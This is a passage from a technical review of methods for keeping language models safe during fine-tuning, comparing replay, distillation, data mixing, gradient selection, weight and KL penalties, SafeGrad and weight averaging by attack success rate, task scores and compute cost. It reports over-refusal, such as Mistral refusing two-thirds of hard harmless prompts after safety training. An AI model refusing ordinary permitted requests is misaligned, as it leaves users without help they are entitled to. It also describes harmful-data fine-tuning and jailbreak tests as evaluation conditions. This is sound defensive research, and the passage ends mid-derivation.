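Training on the stored answers nearly eliminated harmful replies, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the OR-Bench-hard prompts. Distillation kept both models close to their original behavior. This suits Llama, which was already fairly safe, but Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests. Distillation also restored Llama's tendency to refuse difficult harmless prompts, which plain fine-tuning had largely removed.

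Task scores did not reflect any of this. Mistral's average code score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 across the four versions. A developer who measured only ASR and task performance would choose the stored answers and not learn about the over-refusal until customers reported it.

Replay increased the number of training updates per task from 936 to 1,032, or about 10%. Distillation also needs the original model's scores. If the stored answers average 200 tokens, saving a two-byte score at each position for each of Llama 3's roughly 128,000 possible tokens takes about 26 GB, more than the model's weights take up.

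A developer who fine-tunes repeatedly can reuse the stored examples but should test the model after every round. Without replay, fine-tuning on science questions raised Llama's ASR to 10.4% when it was the first round, and the final ASR averaged 47.7% when it was the last.

### Finding the right mixture

The usual remedy for over-refusal is to add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, together with helpful answers. The developer must then obtain another kind of data and tune another proportion. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried an even split between harmful and harmless examples on Mistral, in two task orders. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard fell by 11 points in one order and 15 in the other, while ASR rose by 6 points and 1 point respectively. They kept the total at 500 examples and tried only 0 and 1 for α and β, so someone adapting the method would still have several settings to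 explore.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training on the harmful prompts that a model handled worst. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on safety examples refused 32–36% of plainly harmless prompts. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts phrased like attacks cut this to 14–17%, but the attack success rate on one jailbreak test rose from 2.1% to 5.1%.

Searching for the right balance of safety and over-refusal data adds runs. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) first narrowed the number of safety examples to three candidates, then combined each with five amounts of over-refusal data. Each of the 15 combinations needed both a safety test and an over-refusal test. The final choice was 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 over-refusal examples.

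*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model whose original safety training showed why the proportion of general data matters. Adding refusals without adding general examples cut the general share from 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. After a scan of different shares, the paper recommends 40% general data, which gave 93.8% safe answers (15 of 16 harmful prompts) and 8.8% over-refusal (3 of 34 harmless prompts). With so few prompts, the scan could rule out bad mixtures but not identify the best one. By the formula used earlier for ASR, distinguishing 5% over-refusal from 10% takes about 430 harmless prompts per model, far more than XSTest has.

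### Removing task examples that do damage

A developer can also add no safety data and instead drop the task examples most likely to harm alignment. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that selects examples by the size of their gradients. In each batch, the method sets aside the examples with unusually high or low loss, about a third of the batch. It then computes a separate gradient for each remaining example and trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median size.

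They compared the method with several others on three models, each fine-tuned with LoRA on four tasks in a row. The figures are ASRs averaged across the four stages and three seeds. EWC (elastic weight consolidation) penalizes changes to important weights, with importance estimated using Fisher information. O-LoRA keeps the adapter for each new task orthogonal to earlier ones.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Minutes per epoch |
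|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% | 14.4 |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% | not given |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% | 20.4 |
| Fisher penalty (EWC) | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% | not given |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% | 14.8 |
| Gradient selection | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% | 21.6 |

Gradient selection had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on all three models, and it matched or exceeded plain fine-tuning on task scores. The KL penalty took nearly as long as gradient selection and barely improved safety. EWC made Llama slightly safer on this test, although Bach and colleagues write that it made the model less safe. EWC did worse than plain fine-tuning only on HarmBench, at 31.0% against 27.8%.

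The comparison has weaknesses. Bach and colleagues tried four selection ratios for their own method but report no search for the KL or EWC penalty weights, and a stronger penalty might have worked better. The choice of judge may also have affected the results. The judge was Llama Guard, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues found labelling meaningless one-word replies as unsafe. The examples with large gradients mostly had short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, so part of the gain could come from models that kept writing full sentences.

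Gradient selection avoids the expense of safety data and seems easy to tune, since ASR on Qwen3-4B stayed between 2.7% and 6.6% at selection ratios from 10% to 60%. However, each epoch takes 50% (7.2 minutes) longer, even though the model learns from only a fifth of the data, because computing gradients one example at a time is slow. Two epochs therefore add more GPU time than generating a reusable GR-SAP dataset takes. O-LoRA performed nearly as well on Qwen3-4B and added less than half a minute per epoch, though it lost about 3 points of task performance on Qwen2.5-7B.

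*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives task examples different weights instead of dropping them. The weights move the dataset as a whole closer to a trusted safe collection and further from a harmful one, so the developer has to obtain both.

### Whether data-based methods are cheap

Plain mixing, GR-SAP and most ways of choosing safety examples leave the training code unchanged. The developer only has to combine two files, which is why data-based methods are usually said to take little engineering effort. This is an advantage with commercial fine-tuning services, which generally accept a customer's data but not a new loss function. Distillation and gradient selection do require code changes, because distillation changes the loss and gradient selection changes how the program handles each batch.

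Most of the added cost comes from checking the data and testing for over-refusal. Suppose a plain fine-tuning run costs $5, and a developer generates GR-SAP data, adds it to the task data in three different proportions and tests each model for safety and over-refusal. The extra computing costs about $13. Reading 200 safety examples and 100 answers to harmless prompts, at a minute each, takes five hours and costs $250 to $750 at the wages METR paid.

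A developer may be able to skip some of that reading, because a safety test costing a few cents would detect a dataset as damaging as BeaverTails. Over-refusal is harder to judge from a public test because its importance depends on what customers ask. A firm that answers questions about parcel deliveries may lose almost nothing if its model refuses a quarter of the prompts in XSTest. The same model could be useless to a pharmacy or a computer-security company, whose customers often ask ordinary questions that sound dangerous. Someone who knows the business would have to write the test prompts for such a company.

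## Regularization-based methods and the cost of keeping the original weights

A developer can also protect alignment by changing the training loss, with little or no added safety data. The general form is

L(θ) = task loss(θ) + λ · P(θ, θ₀)

Here θ is the current weights, θ₀ is the original model's weights, and λ is the strength of the penalty P. Setting λ = 0 gives plain fine-tuning, while a very large λ returns the original model. The developer therefore has to keep some record of the original model and find a suitable λ.

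### Penalties on the weights

The simplest penalty is the squared distance between the two sets of weights:

P = Σ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

This holds every weight equally firmly, although some probably matter far more for refusals than others. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which dates from 2017, holds the important weights more firmly:

P = ½ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

The importance Fᵢ of a weight θᵢ, or its Fisher value, is the average of (∂ log p(y | x; θ₀) / ∂θᵢ)² over prompts x and answers y from the earlier training. It is large when a small change in the weight strongly changes how probable those answers are. *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two weights whose Fisher values are 9 and 1. The penalty for moving the first weight is nine times the penalty for moving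 the second by the same amount.

The formula comes from treating the earlier training as evidence about where good weights lie. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that EWC approximates this evidence with a bell curve centred on θ₀. A full Fisher matrix would also describe how pairs of weights interact, but *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) notes that the memory this matrix needs grows with the square of the number of weights. For 7 billion weights, the matrix would have 49 billion billion entries, so developers usually keep one value per weight.

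Alssum and colleagues, who adapted EWC to safety, note that such penalties need no stored safety data during fine-tuning. But someone must first compute the Fisher values from the model's safety data, which a developer who downloads the model rarely has. Das and colleagues describe computing the values from the loss on the new task instead, which should mainly find the weights that matter for that task. Some of these weights may also matter for safety, since they report that even small updates along the most sensitive directions made models refuse fewer harmful prompts. Their full method also has at least four strengths to set, and testing every combination of four values for four strengths would take 256 runs.

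Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, penalize distance from a recent checkpoint instead of the original model. Their method alternates between 100 steps on safety examples and 900 steps on the task. In each phase, it adds a "proximal term":

P = ½ ‖w − w_prev‖²

where w_prev stands for the weights at the end of the previous phase. The strength, which they write as ρ, plays the part of λ. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on film reviews, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data, and tried several strengths:

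| ρ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 49.0% | 47.4% | 41.7% | 40.9% | 37.1% | 36.3% |
| Task accuracy | 95.4% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 95.1% | 94.6% | 94.5% |

Lisa's default regularization strength is 1. Raising it to 10 reduced harmful answers but lowered accuracy by about half a point, and the best value may be higher still. Lisa made no real difference when the fine-tuning data was harmless. The model gave harmful answers 34.9% of the time with Lisa and 34.6% with plain fine-tuning, compared with about 34% before fine-tuning.

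One baseline in the same paper is called EWC, but the paper describes it as a penalty on plain squared distance from the aligned weights, with no Fisher values. Its accuracy on the contaminated film reviews fell to 11.6%, when guessing between two labels would give about 50%. Lisa's own penalty, used without any safety data, kept accuracy at 87.3% and gave fewer harmful answers (32.3%, against 41.8% for the baseline). The baseline's failure therefore looks more like a poor choice of penalty strength than a flaw in weight penalties.

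AsFT, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *AsFT*, leaves one direction free. It takes the difference d between the aligned model's weights and those of the unaligned base model from which it came. If Δ is the change made by fine-tuning, the penalty covers only the part of Δ perpendicular to d:

P = ‖Δ − d (d·Δ)/(d·d)‖²

Yang and colleagues chose d because Llama-2-7B stayed safe about 13 times further along it than along a direction learned from harmful data. They fine-tuned the model's chat version on news classification, with 0% to 20% harmful data. On average, AsFT cut harmful answers from 21.5% to 4.1% and left accuracy about the same. With no harmful data, harmful answers fell from 2.4% to 1.6%.

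It is less clear that the benefit comes from the direction itself. Almost every update is nearly perpendicular to d. Harmful updates had a cosine similarity of 0.0006 with it, and random ones 0.0085. If the weights form one long vector, as in the formula above, d accounts for less than 0.01% of such an update's squared length. AsFT's penalty is then almost identical to the squared distance from the original weights, which can be computed without a base model. The two may differ more in practice because the published version works matrix by matrix, but none of the baselines penalizes distance from the original weights, so the experiments don't compare the two penalties.

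Yang and colleagues also say that any λ from 0.1 to 10 is generally good enough. But AsFT did poorly at a λ of 1 in Entesari and Fazlyab's mathematics test, which suggests that not every value in this range works for harder cases.

### Penalties on the outputs

A KL penalty compares what the two models would write. For one training text, it is

P = Σₜ Σᵥ p₀(v) log [p₀(v) / p_θ(v)]

where t runs over positions in the text and v over every token in the vocabulary. The reference model gives token v the probability p₀(v) at that position, and the current model gives it p_θ(v). Many different sets of weights can produce nearly the same answers, so this leaves the model more room to learn than a weight penalty of similar strictness.

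The penalty acts directly only on the texts for which the developer computes it. If those are mathematics problems, the model stays close to the original on those but may still drift on requests for malware. Computing the penalty on harmful prompts addresses this drift more directly, but the developer then needs a set of harmful prompts.

The strength of the penalty can also change during training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a KL penalty that fades over time to stop a model from picking up unwanted traits from seemingly unrelated data. Both the timing and the strength of the penalty matter in that method, so a developer who adopts a schedule has to tune the timing as well as λ.

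### Disk, GPU memory and the extra forward pass

Seven billion weights take 14 GB at 16 bits each and 28 GB at 32 bits. Most open models come in a 16-bit format, so a 16-bit copy usually loses nothing. The table shows what the penalties need for full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Penalty | Extra arrays | 16-bit | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared weight distance | Original weights | 14 GB | 28 GB |
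| EWC | Original weights, Fisher values | 28 GB | 56 GB |
| Lisa | Weights from the previous phase | 14 GB | 28 GB |
| AsFT | Original weights, safety direction | 28 GB | 56 GB |
| KL penalty | Original weights | 14 GB | 28 GB |

Squared gradients can be too small for float16, a common 16-bit format, so Fisher values may need a format with a wider range. Storing only the largest values saves space. *FisherEdit* (2026), which is about changing individual facts in a model, reports that the top 1% of Fisher values in one layer made up 17% to 53% of the total, depending on the model. Keeping the top 10% preserved about 60% to 70% of the method's advantage. For 7 billion weights, the top 10% of values and a map of their positions would take about 2.3 GB instead of 14 GB. Nobody seems to have checked whether keeping only the largest values also preserves refusals.

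Storing the original weights is cheap. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte a month, a 14 GB copy costs 28 cents a month, and one copy serves every model that the developer fine-tunes from it. If the original is a public download, the developer may not need a copy, but it is sensible to keep one in case the publisher withdraws the model. The search takes up far more disk space. Twenty-four full fine-tuning runs with five saved checkpoints each fill 1,680 GB, which costs about $34 a month until someone deletes the checkpoints from failed runs.

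GPU memory is more expensive. Full fine-tuning with the Adam optimizer commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, for the weights, gradients and Adam's running averages. That is 112 GB for this model, not counting the memory for the training text. A 16-bit reference copy adds 14 GB, or 12.5%, and the running average of the weights in EMA takes about the same amount. LoRA uses much less memory, because the frozen weights take 14 GB and the adapter very little, so loading a second model would roughly double LoRA's total.

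With a weight penalty, the training program can keep the reference copy in CPU memory and move it to the GPU one layer at a time. At 25 GB a second, moving a 14 GB copy takes about 0.6 seconds per training step, or about nine minutes over 1,000 steps, if the transfers don't overlap with other work.

A KL penalty also takes computing time, because the reference model must process the text too. For a model with N weights, a forward pass takes about 2N arithmetic operations per token. In full fine-tuning, the backward pass takes about 4N more, half to carry the error back through the layers and half to compute a gradient for each weight. LoRA skips most of the second half because the original weights are frozen.

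| | Plain step | With a reference forward pass | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6N | 8N | 33% |
| LoRA | 4N | 6N | 50% |

Bach and colleagues' KL penalty lengthened a LoRA epoch by 42%, which fits the estimate reasonably well. The increase is larger if the penalty uses separate safety prompts, because the current model has to process those too. Weight penalties add almost no arithmetic.

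### Avoiding a second copy

With LoRA, the program can get the reference model by switching off the adapter, so both models use the same 14 GB of weights. The KL penalty still needs its extra forward pass, but no extra weights. Squared weight distance needs neither, because θ − θ₀ is BA, which the program already has.

EWC benefits less. It still needs a Fisher value for each entry of W, and freezing W doesn't shrink that array.

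Switching off the adapter restores the original model only if the adapter has been kept separate from W. A developer who merges the adapter into W after the first task and then trains a new one can switch back to the merged model, but not to the original. Developers who fine-tune repeatedly can avoid this problem by keeping the original weights on disk or keeping every adapter.

The developer can also run the reference model once and save its outputs. The training texts don't change between epochs or runs, so the saved outputs remain valid throughout the search. With 24 LoRA runs of three epochs each, the reference model processes the data once instead of 72 times, and the computing it adds drops from 50% of a plain run to less than 1%. This doesn't work when the model generates new text during training, as in most reinforcement learning.

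The space this takes depends on how much of each prediction the developer saves. Suppose the data has 5,000 examples of 200 tokens each, a million tokens in total, and the vocabulary has 128,000 entries.

| Saved for each token of text | Total size |
|---|---|
| Probability of the actual next token | 2 MB |
| 50 most likely tokens and their probabilities | 300 MB |
| Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | 256 GB |

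Saving the reference model's outputs over the whole vocabulary takes 18 times as much space as the model itself, so running the model again is often more practical for a dataset of this size. For 100 safety examples of the same length, the full record takes only 5 GB and is clearly worth saving.

One probability per token isn't enough to compute the KL penalty exactly. But if the reference model wrote the texts itself, by sampling from its own probabilities, a simpler route exists:

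average of −log p_θ(y | x) = KL penalty + a constant

The left side is the ordinary training loss on the reference model's own answers. The constant depends only on the reference model, so it doesn't affect training. Fine-tuning on enough sampled answers therefore has the same effect, on average, as a KL penalty on those prompts, and it needs no stored probabilities or weights. This may help explain why Fraser and colleagues saw much less damage when a model trained on its own answers. Training on the full distribution is still less noisy when there are only a few examples.

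### Constrained fine-tuning and the choice of strength

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) introduces a loss that needs only one reference probability per token. The loss is meant to hold the first few tokens of an answer in place while the rest changes freely, because the researchers found that safety training mostly changes those first tokens. Unaligned Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test prompts, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot".

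Their loss for one example is

−Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log [p_θ(yₜ) / p₀(yₜ)])

where yₜ is the token at position t, σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and βₜ sets the strength at that position. It isn't literally a task loss plus a penalty, though they also derive it from an objective with a KL penalty of strength βₜ. The effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary gradient for each token multiplied by

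wₜ = 2σ(βₜ log [p₀(yₜ) / p_θ(yₜ)])

At the start, the two models agree and wₜ is 1. If training then doubles a token's probability, wₜ falls to 0.4 with β = 2, so the model learns that token much more slowly. With β = 0.1, wₜ falls only to 0.97.

In the main version, β is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Qi and colleagues compared this with using the same β for every token. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first column of results comes from fine-tuning on 100 explicitly harmful examples, and the others come from fine-tuning on harmless data.

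| Strength | ASR, harmful examples | ASR, dialogue summaries | ASR, mathematics | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 88.9% | 23.4% | 3.3% | 41.7% |
| Strong on the first five tokens | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 37.4% |
| 0.1 everywhere | 86.2% | 3.9% | 4.0% | 39.4% |
| 0.5 everywhere | 7.2% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 34.8% |
| 2.0 everywhere | 0.5% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

A weak constraint on the first tokens gave almost no protection against harmful examples. A strong constraint on every token gave the most protection, but the model then solved only 2.1% of the mathematics problems, compared with 25.5% before any fine-tuning. Raising the constraint's strength from 0.5 to 2.0 took the mathematics score from slightly low to too low to be useful. A developer who copied a value from another project could easily make the constraint too strong, and would need to test a few strengths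 to notice.

Learning-rate warm-up, rather than the constraint, is probably why the weak setting seems to work well on the harmless summaries. All the constrained runs raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10 steps, and the plain run in the table did not. When Qi and colleagues added the same warm-up to plain fine-tuning, its ASR on the summaries fell from 23.4% to 3.8%. The constrained loss without warm-up left it at 23.1%. For a firm with clean data, warm-up may therefore provide most of the benefit, and it adds no compute. With the harmful examples, warm-up alone did not help (89.4%), and the constraint was essential.

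With the main version, Llama lost 4.3 points on mathematics, while Gemma-1.1-7B lost none. A developer therefore can't use a paper that tested a different model to estimate the performance loss.

Suppose a plain LoRA run of three epochs costs $5, and the developer tries four regularization strengths where one plain run would otherwise have been enough. With a reference forward pass at every step, the four runs cost $30, or $25 more than the single plain run. If the developer computes the reference outputs once and saves them before training, the extra cost falls to about $16, of which $15 pays for the three additional runs and less than $1 for running the original model.

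### What SafeGrad gains from a reference model

SafeGrad offers a rare direct measurement of what a reference model costs and what it achieves. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compute two gradients at each step, one for the task (g_task) and one for safety (g_safe). If the two conflict, meaning that g_task · g_safe is negative, the method removes the conflicting part of the task gradient:

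g′ = g_task − (g_task · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

For example, a task gradient of (3, −1) and a safety gradient of (0, 2) give a g′ of (3, 0). The method then updates the model using g′ + ρ g_safe, where ρ is the weight on safety.

The safety gradient can come from ordinary training on harmful prompts paired with refusals, which needs no reference model, or from the KL penalty on the same prompts. Yi and colleagues compared both losses with plain fine-tuning and Lisa on Gemma-3-4B, which they trained with LoRA for 1,000 steps on film reviews. The safety scores are for training data with 20% harmful examples, and every method except plain fine-tuning also used 100 safety examples.

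| Method | GB-hours | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 7.32 | 54.1% | 94.4% |
| SafeGrad without a reference model | 14.43 | 11.7% | 93.7% |
| Lisa | 18.31 | 43.3% | 93.9% |
| SafeGrad with a reference model | 27.71 | 4.4% | 93.5% |

The first 7.11 additional GB-hours cut harmful answers by 42.4 points. Adding the reference model took another 13.28 GB-hours and cut harmful answers by a further 7.3 points. Yi and colleagues recommend the version without the reference model when compute is scarce.

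The version with a reference model could probably use far fewer GB-hours. A second gradient should double the time of a LoRA step, by the arithmetic above, which matches the rise from 7.32 to 14.43 GB-hours. The reference model's forward pass should add only another 25%. The total nearly doubled instead, which suggests that the program held a second copy of the weights, and the paper mentions a separate reference model. Switching off the adapter to compute the reference outputs would bring the figure down to about 18 GB-hours. Saving those outputs for the 100 safety examples should bring it close to 14.43, but would take several gigabytes of disk space.

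The differences in cost are small. If an 80 GB card costs $2.50 an hour and each job is charged only for its share of the memory, the plain run costs 23 cents, while SafeGrad costs 45 cents without a reference model and 87 cents with one. For a model this small, an extra hour of an engineer's time costs far more than the reference model.

The figure for Lisa is harder to interpret because published measurements differ widely. Huang and colleagues found that Lisa took 8.3% more time and 6.5% more memory than plain fine-tuning, or about 15% more GB-hours. In SafeGrad's table, the increase in GB-hours is 150%. The model and the code may explain the gap, but unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't, since Lisa's first author also worked on SafeGrad. Overheads evidently depend heavily on the implementation, so a developer should time a few hundred steps before relying on a published figure.

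The reference model helps most when safety examples are scarce. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful and there were only 10 safety examples, models trained with SafeGrad gave harmful answers 31.5% of the time without the reference model and 4.6% with it. Without the reference model, SafeGrad needed about 100 safety examples to match the version that used it. But refusals are easy to produce, as Pham and colleagues showed, so most developers could write more safety examples instead of using a reference model.

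SafeGrad also seems easy to tune. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 100 lowered harmful answers from 4.4% to 3.4% and accuracy from 93.9% to 92.8%, so the default of 1 is probably good enough without a search.

SafeGrad's advantage depends on how much of the data is harmful. On entirely harmless data, the two gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.02, so on average SafeGrad had no conflict to remove. With 5% harmful data, mixing in the safety examples did as well as SafeGrad with a reference model (3.1% harmful answers against 3.3%). With 25%, mixing produced 37.5% harmful answers and SafeGrad 4.2%. SafeGrad therefore suits a company that runs a fine-tuning service better than one that screens its own data. Yi and colleagues measured only harmful answers and task accuracy, so their results would not show any increase in over-refusal.

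### Six training objectives compared

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared a KL penalty on harmless data with five other training methods. They used the same data, LoRA settings and learning rate for each, and trained on between 25,000 and 800,000 tokens. They then tried five jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They also measured persona drift, which is how far a model's answers to personality questions shifted towards traits such as narcissism.

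The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The ASRs are averages over the training lengths and jailbreaks, and the column for other tasks averages scores in engineering, law and cybersecurity.

| Objective | What it adds to training | ASR, mathematics | ASR, other tasks | Persona drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Nothing | 8.5% | 12.2% | Largest |
| Inoculation prompting | Requests for bad behaviour in half the prompts | 10.1% | 11.8% | Nearly as large |
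| DPO | Pairs of better and worse answers | 9.1% | 11.6% | Clear |
| Conditional fine-tuning | A "safe" or "unsafe" marker on each prompt | 9.5% | 11.6% | Reduced |
| ORPO | Supervised loss plus pairs of safe and unsafe answers | 6.8% | 11.6% | None detected |
| KL penalty | Reference model | 11.5% | 11.6% | None detected |

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that ORPO and the KL penalty substantially limit both jailbreaks and persona drift when training is long. The averages support this for persona drift but not for the KL penalty's effect on jailbreaks. On mathematics, the KL penalty had the highest attack success rate (ASR) of the six objectives, exceeding supervised fine-tuning by more than the uncertainty in the two figures. On the other tasks, the six objectives' ASRs were too close to distinguish. However, the averages include short training runs, in which the objectives hardly differed.

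The choice of prompts may explain the mixed result. The formula in the paper applies the KL penalty to the training prompts, while SafeGrad applies it to harmful ones. (The printed formula subtracts the penalty, which would reward moving away from the original model, but the description shows this is a misprint.) Staying close to the original model on mathematics problems might preserve its general manner but not its response to a jailbreak. Bach and colleagues' KL penalty also did little for safety, but in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, matching the original model on stored safety prompts kept refusals close to their original level.

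The strength of the KL penalty is another possible reason. Vennemeyer and colleagues used a single KL weight, 0.001, so we can't tell from their results what 0.01 would have done. They also gave each objective the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of compute. If a reference forward pass adds 50% to the compute of a LoRA step, a KL run on 400,000 tokens uses as much compute as a supervised run on 600,000.

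They recommend inoculation prompting as a practical default because it needs no reference model or additional data. After 800,000 tokens of mathematics training, it solved 73.5% of the problems with an ASR of 9.3%, while ORPO solved 60.0% with an ASR of 8.7%. Inoculation prompting takes little extra work, since the developer only edits prompts. There is less evidence that it is safer than supervised fine-tuning. Its average ASR on mathematics was 1.6 points higher, and it did little to stop persona drift.

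## Optimizer-based methods: learning rate, batch size and weight averaging

A developer can also change how training turns gradients into weight updates, without changing the data or the loss. Every fine-tuning run already has a learning rate and a batch size, so tuning them requires no new code or safety data. Almost all of the expense comes from the training runs, and it depends on how many of them the developer would have made anyway.

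### How the settings limit movement

In plain gradient descent, one update is

θ_new = θ_old − αg

where α is the learning rate and g is the average gradient over a batch. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, also divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. One update then moves a weight by roughly α at most, however steep the loss is. With N examples and B of them in each batch, an epoch has N/B updates, so a weight can't move much further than α × N/B per epoch.

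With 14,400 examples and a learning rate of 0.00002, a batch size of 16 gives 900 updates per epoch and a limit of about 0.018. A batch size of 64 gives 225 updates and a limit of about 0.0045. Using a larger batch at the same learning rate is therefore partly just training less, so the developer has to check that the model still learns its task.

Most weights stay well inside the limit because gradients from different batches partly cancel out. In plain gradient descent with learning rate α and batch size B, the consistent part of the gradient moves a weight in proportion to αT over T updates. Random differences between batches add up more slowly, in proportion to α√(T/B). Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of epochs leaves the consistent part unchanged and cuts the random part by 29%. If the random part causes some of the damage to safety, this change can reduce the damage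 without reducing what the model learns, but it doubles the compute.

Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients from several small batches before each update. Eight batches of 8 give nearly the same update as one batch of 64 but need only enough memory for 8 examples. A search that treats batch size and accumulation as separate settings therefore repeats nearly equivalent runs. For example, batches of 8, 16, 32 and 64 with accumulation over 1, 2, 4 and 8 batches make 16 combinations but only seven different effective batch sizes.

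### Tuning and weight averaging on Llama 2

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that the loss of safety often comes from poor optimization choices, not an inherent trade-off. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and Alpaca, varying the learning rate, batch size, gradient accumulation and number of epochs, with more epochs for the slower settings so they could catch up. They also tried an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights, with the default learning rate and batch size.

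The table compares these with a penalty on squared weight distance, replay, and A-GEM, which corrects any update that conflicts with the gradient on stored safety examples. Usefulness is GPT-4o's 1-to-10 rating of the model's answers on MT-Bench, a test of instruction following.

| Method | Safety data | Dolly ASR | Dolly usefulness | Alpaca ASR | Alpaca usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | No | 15.96% | 4.46 | 18.46% | 4.98 |
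| Best tuned settings | No | 4.62% | 4.89 | 8.08% | 4.67 |
| EMA | No | 2.70% | 4.33 | 3.08% | 5.38 |
| Replay | Yes | 4.81% | 4.30 | 9.81% | 4.97 |
| A-GEM | Yes | 0.58% | 3.81 | 2.31% | 4.16 |
| Squared weight distance | No | 14.42% | 3.81 | 18.46% | 4.13 |

Tuning, which used no safety data, did about as well as replay. A-GEM was the safest method but lost usefulness on both datasets. The squared-distance penalty barely helped, though the results cover only one strength. On Dolly, LoRA reached 3.72%, and it may require the fewest extra resources because many developers already use it. However, it isn't reliable protection, since some of the LoRA-trained models described earlier lost much of their safety.

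The usefulness scores are less precise than they look. Another table in the paper gives plain fine-tuning on Dolly a score of 3.88 instead of 4.46, with the same ASR of 15.96%. Most of the differences between methods on Dolly are no larger than this 0.58-point gap.

Tuning was less successful on two other models. On Qwen2.5-3B, it cut the ASR from 63.46% to 13.27%, while EMA cut it to 3.08%. On Phi-3, tuning cut the ASR from 49.04% to 18.27%, while EMA cut it to 1.54%. Tuning also seems to have caused some over-refusal. Scores on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks fell by 5 to 9 points on all three models after tuning. Llama's score fell from 80.48% to 74.76% with tuning, but only to 80.00% with EMA.

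The choice of dataset affected ASR as much as any training setting did. Fine-tuning Llama on 15,000 examples from Orca, another instruction dataset, gave an ASR of zero, and 50,000 examples gave 0.19%. A developer whose data has as little effect on safety as Orca still needs to run a safety test but does not need a retention method.

### Whether EMA is safer than tuning

The ASRs come from 520 harmful prompts, and the judge counted any answer without a refusal phrase as unsafe. On Dolly, the ASRs correspond to 83 unsafe answers for plain fine-tuning, 24 for the tuned settings and 14 for EMA. The drop from 83 to 24 is about six standard errors by the sampling-error formula used earlier, so chance in the choice of prompts can't explain it. The drop from 24 to 14 is 1.7 standard errors (p ≈ 0.10), which is too small to show a real difference.

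Both models answered the same questions, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison might settle whether their failure rates differ, but Kim and colleagues report only the totals. If at least nine of EMA's 14 failures were also among the tuned model's 24, the difference would be significant at the 5% level in an exact paired test.

Their other results favour EMA more clearly. GPT-4o also rated the harmfulness of the answers to these prompts from 1 (safe) to 5, and the average was 1.338 for the tuned model and 1.024 for EMA. If the tuned model's 24 answers without refusal phrases had all scored 5 and the rest had scored 1, its average would have been only 1.185. At least 20 of its other answers must therefore have scored above 1, so the phrase search probably missed some harm. EMA was also clearly safer on Alpaca, and its ASR on a set of jailbreaks was 37.25%, against 48.85% for the tuned model. On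 Qwen, though, the tuned model had a slightly lower ASR on the jailbreaks than EMA (66.70% against 70.55%).

These comparisons show that one trained Llama was safer than another, but they are weaker evidence that one method is safer than the other, because the tables give a single figure for each setting, with no spread across seeds. If the ASR varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the earlier example, chance alone could easily produce the 1.9-point gap on Dolly.

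### What the averaging equation does

Kim and colleagues define the average as

aₜ = η aₜ₋₁ + (1 − η) θₜ

where θₜ stands for the trained weights after update t, and η is the weight given to the previous average. The average starts at the original model, so a₀ = θ₀. They say that this preserves safety knowledge from the original model. With the values they used, the equation as written can hardly do that.

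In the usual arrangement, which *EMASAM* (2026) describes, training ignores the average, and the developer uses it in place of the trained weights at the end. Substituting the equation into itself, as *TRACER* (2026) does, gives

aₜ = ηᵗ θ₀ + (1 − η) Σₖ ηᵗ⁻ᵏ θₖ

with k running from 1 to t. At η = 0.25, the original model's share is 25% after one update, 0.1% after five and less than one in a million after ten. After 900 updates, 75% of the average is the latest weights and 19% the ones just before, so the result should behave almost exactly like plain fine-tuning. Keeping half of the original model for 900 updates would take an η of about 0.9992.

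Suppose instead that each update starts from the average. If the optimizer's step is −αuₜ, then

aₜ = η aₜ₋₁ + (1 − η)(aₜ₋₁ − αuₜ) = aₜ₋₁ − (1 − η)αuₜ

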